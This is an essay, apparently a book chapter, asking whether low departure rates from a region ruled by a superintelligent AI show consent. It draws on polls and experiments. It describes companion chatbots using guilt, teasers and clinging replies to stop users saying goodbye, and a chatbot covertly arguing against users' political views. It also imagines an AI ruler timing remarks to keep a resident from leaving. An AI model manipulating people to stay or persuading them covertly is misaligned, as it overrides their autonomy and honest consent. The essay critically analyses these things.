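A premium of 17 per cent is large enough to matter in an ordinary job or business, but a superintelligence could easily offer people more than that to stay. In Ana's arithmetic, life under the AI was worth 100 points and life across the border 70. If self-government made life across the border 17 per cent better for her, it would be worth about 82. She would stay even if moving were free, though she would still mind having no vote. The laboratory figure comes from single decisions with small stakes, so nobody should apply it literally to a country. But it shows how a good ruler could keep almost everyone even if many of them wanted more control.

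People's reasons for wanting control make their contentment harder to interpret. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) tested three possible motives in France and Japan: desire for power, for independence from others, and for self-reliance. Only self-reliance had a significant effect. If that holds more widely, an AI could satisfy most people by letting them run their own farms, shops and kitchens, while keeping the power to flood any valley it chose. A republican would say the AI still dominated them as much as before, though perhaps few of them would feel dominated.

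### What people say about AI in government

Pollsters can ask people directly whether they accept an AI's authority. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* describes a recent poll of likely American voters aged 18 to 39. They were asked about a proposal to take power from most human lawmakers and let an advanced AI control the majority of public policy decisions. The proposal was supported by 41 per cent of respondents, including 21 per cent of respondents who supported it strongly, and opposed by 49 per cent.

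The Heartland Institute, which campaigns on public policy, sponsored the poll in late 2025. The Christian Post reports a sample of 1,496 people and a margin of error of three points. The sample is large enough to show that the idea has real support among younger voters, but the poll left out everyone over 39.

People seem much less willing to let AI decide when a survey names particular decisions. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one American adult in ten would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or faster medical treatment. Depending on the decision, between 45 and 54 per cent would not allow AI any part in it. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports that people in Britain and Japan were open to politicians using AI as a tool but strongly resisted letting it make the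 decisions.

The two American results are compatible because they cover different age groups and questions. A young voter who is tired of politicians might like the idea of replacing them and still want a human to decide whether his brother gets parole. The narrower questions are more useful for judging Ana's case because she objects to a particular decision.

The Rutgers survey also shows why use is a poor sign of approval. It found that 72 per cent of adults had used a major AI tool, and 27 per cent used one every day. Katherine Ognyanova, who helped write the report, says that people adopt AI "because it is useful, convenient or expected of us". Other polls suggest that many do so with misgivings. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. Verasight's *How Americans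 want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) found that most people doubted they had any influence over how AI is governed.

Millions of people therefore use AI while wishing that its makers would slow down. Counting users as supporters of the current pace would repeat Locke's mistake of treating travel on a country's highways as consent to its government.

### Making a decision seem legitimate

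In a survey experiment, unlike a poll, researchers can change one feature of a decision and see whether people judge it differently. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a German experiment in which Starke and Lünich compared human officials, AI systems, and officials helped by AI. Participants consistently saw decisions by AI alone as illegitimate, and thought better of AI that supported human decision-makers.

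*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) surveyed 1,201 people in Britain about AI in tax administration, welfare and bail decisions. When descriptions of the AI emphasised efficiency, people trusted the government more but felt less in control. When the descriptions emphasised that its use might be hard to understand, challenge or reverse, both trust and the sense of control fell. Residents of Ana's region might feel the same mixture of trust and powerlessness, and their departures would show only the combined effect of the two.

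All these experiments measure perceived legitimacy. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) shows how much the presentation of a decision can affect it. An AI interviewer collected people's personal experiences of a policy issue, and an interactive display showed those experiences beside the predicted support for each policy. All 181 participants then saw decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who had used the display rated the decisions as more legitimate than those who had not, and said they understood other people's views better.

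This could be a very good tool for a democracy, where people who lose a vote have to live with those who won. Ana's ruler could also use it to introduce her to families downstream whose wells run dry every August. She might sincerely conclude, perhaps correctly, that the reservoir was fair. But the display would not give her a vote, an appeal or any other control over the decision, so the AI would have no more right to flood her valley than it had before.

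Another weakness of surveys here is that the respondents have never lived under an AI. The players in the original punishment experiment changed their minds after a few rounds. People who now reject rule by AI might overwhelmingly approve of it after twenty years of excellent hospitals. Their approval would be good evidence that they liked the hospitals, but not that the AI had been entitled to take charge.

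### Staying because everyone else does

The clearest evidence that people can stay with something they wish did not exist comes from social media. In an experiment reported in *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, and then how much they would need if everyone on campus gave it up together.

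The researchers later drew a random sum of money for some of the offers. A student received the offer only if her earlier answers implied that she would accept it, so she could not gain by exaggerating.

| Average value of four weeks' access to current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only I give it up | $55 | $47 |
| Other participants on campus are also asked to give it up | $39 | $37 |
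| All participants on campus, including me, give it up | −$24 | −$6 |

A minus sign means the average user would pay to make it happen. The average TikTok user would want $55 to quit on her own but would pay $24 to have everyone quit with her. Students who didn't use the platforms wanted them gone even more.

The students who wished TikTok would disappear said they stayed mainly because they feared missing out on what everyone else was seeing. Anyone who looked only at departures would conclude that they loved the platform. The congregation in Ana's valley stayed for much the same reason as the students, because each member expected the others to stay.

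Users disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. About 60 per cent of TikTok users, but only 46 per cent of Instagram users, put a negative value on the platform when everyone could leave. When asked directly, only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it. Paying for a month's break on one campus is also a much smaller step than abolishing a platform, and students may depend on one another's attention more than older people do.

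Bursztyn and colleagues included a mapping app for comparison, and only 5 per cent of people wanted to live in a world without it. The app is useful to a person whether or not her friends have it, and people who don't use it lose nothing when others do. Continued use is therefore fairly good evidence that people are glad the app exists. Ana's region is only partly like the mapping app. Its hospitals would still be worth having if half the population left, but a choir, a dialect or a market in local apples would not survive.

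A ruler could therefore have two million residents, none of whom would leave alone, but nearly all of whom would go if they could leave together. Its annual departure figures would be the same as those of a ruler everybody loved.

### When the service answers a goodbye

Ana has to ask the AI for her car, so the AI can reply before she leaves. When people ask to leave, some companies already use the reply to keep them from leaving.

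De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular apps that offer chatbots as friends, partners or sources of emotional support. They had a language model pose as a user, chat briefly with each app and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, an average of 37 per cent of replies to these goodbyes used emotional pressure. Some made the user feel guilty, some hinted at a secret, and some described the chatbot grabbing the user's arm.

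The share ranged from 13.5 per cent of replies on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, never did it. Flourish is run by a public benefit corporation to support mental health. So chatbots can let people leave politely, and the other companies had a commercial reason to keep users talking.

To test whether the pressure worked, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye. After a friendly farewell, people on average stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. When the chatbot instead said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, people stayed another 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. Much of this effect was explained by curiosity, but none by enjoyment.

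The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had carried on after one of the manipulative replies. In about three-quarters of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, and one offered to come back after eight that evening. These people were still in the conversation, but they can't reasonably be said to have agreed to stay.

In a further experiment with 1,137 people, clinging or threatening replies made participants more likely to say that they would stop using such an app. The hint of a secret, which had delayed people most effectively, did not have this effect, although participants recognised it as somewhat manipulative.

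A delay of a minute and a half is trivial, and none of these people was deciding where to live. But a superintelligence would know much more about Ana than a companion app knows about a stranger. It could gently and truthfully mention that her mother asks after her every afternoon. It might say this out of kindness, and Ana might want to know. But she couldn't tell whether the AI had chosen that moment to inform her or to keep her from leaving, which is another reason to prefer a public bus.

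### Could an AI talk people into staying?

Two studies from 2026 seem to give opposite answers about how far AI can change people's minds.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 written conversations. The humans included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and champion debaters. The debaters had chosen the political topics, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for cash prizes. They moved people's opinions by an average of 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further.

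The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it could produce. It wrote about 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and replied almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people were very bad at telling when the other side had made things up.

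The AI could affect what people did as well as what they thought. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot, gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it, and then studied them for eight more. For some users, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others used a normal chatbot for the eight weeks and then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

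Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's views vary. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the covert argument moved opinion by roughly 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance, and the open conversation moved it by roughly 21.

The effect was weak partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy, and 40 per cent of users never saw it mentioned. But people who were likely to hear more of the arguments didn't change their minds more, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. A passing remark seems to persuade much less than a long discussion. The covert arguments also made users slightly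 less willing to keep using the chatbot.

The studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Both found that AI is very persuasive when someone spends several minutes discussing a subject with it. Velez and colleagues add that people rarely have such discussions about politics unless somebody pays them. Their experiment is the better guide to how well a company could secretly influence an election through its chatbot, because the company's users mostly talk about other things and can switch to a rival, and outsiders can test the chatbot for bias.

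Ana lacks most of these protections. She has to raise the subject of leaving to ask for the car, which gives the AI a chance to persuade her to stay. Switching governments is harder than closing an app. Outsiders can test the AI's answers only if it lets them. Hackenburg and colleagues' results are therefore more relevant to the day she asks to leave, and those come from systems far weaker than a superintelligence.

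Their follow-up is somewhat reassuring, because five to ten months after the conversations the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If Ana could ask for the car again the following spring, a persuasive conversation might only delay her. But if the AI offered the car for two weeks a year, as Russian landlords had to let peasants leave around St George's Day, an effect that lasted two weeks would be enough to keep her for another year.

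We can't infer from either study what thirteen years in the AI's schools would do. Velez and colleagues saw no sign that the effect grew over eight weeks, but they studied only one policy and told their chatbot to be discreet. A teacher has a child's attention for hours every day and chooses which subjects come up.

If the AI gives Ana true and relevant reasons to stay, and she weighs them and agrees, she has decided better than she would have without them. But the people in these experiments could not tell good information from bad, and Ana would be judging a much better persuader. Her decision would mean more if she could check what the AI told her with someone it did not control, and if she could book her seat on the bus before the conversation.

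### When few departures do show agreement

An objector might stay because she is attached to people or places, because the AI has persuaded her, or because nobody will go with her. An outside investigator could look for each reason separately.

| Why an objector might stay | What an investigator could do | What would suggest hidden objectors |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment | Compare residents who have strong family and local ties with similar residents who have few | The people with few ties leave much more often |
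| Persuasion | Offer some residents, chosen at random, independent advice and a way to leave without speaking to the AI | These residents leave more often than the rest |
| Lack of company | Collect secret pledges to leave if enough others do | Many people sign who would never go alone |

The AI could not run these tests itself, because people afraid of it would hide their views and it could persuade them while questioning them. The investigator would also need to offer real places abroad, since a pledge to leave means little if no country will admit the people who sign.

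If all three tests found few hidden objectors, a low departure rate would be strong evidence that people preferred living under the AI to the alternatives. The young engineer, who can leave easily and reads foreign newspapers, is the best person to watch. If she and almost everyone like her stayed year after year, it would be unreasonable to insist that they were secretly unhappy.

Unlike the other two reasons for staying, attachment doesn't involve a mistake or a trick. Ana's love for her valley is a good reason to live there. But she loved it before the AI arrived and would love it under any government, so we can't tell from her staying which government she accepts.

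Even the engineer's decision to stay shows only that she prefers to live there. It is evidence of consent only if it also meets Simmons's conditions and the AI was entitled to set the terms.

High departure rates are ambiguous too, because people also leave well-governed countries to marry, study or find better weather. An AI that made travel easy might lose many residents who thought its rule was legitimate. An investigator would have to ask people why they left, preferably after they had arrived in their new home.

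A departure rate is also an average, whereas consent theorists want to know whether each person consents. If one resident in 200 leaves each year, the 199 who remain may include 150 contented people like the engineer, 48 who have never thought about it, and Ana. The engineer can accept the AI's authority over her own life by staying, but she can't accept it on behalf of a neighbour who wants to keep her orchard.
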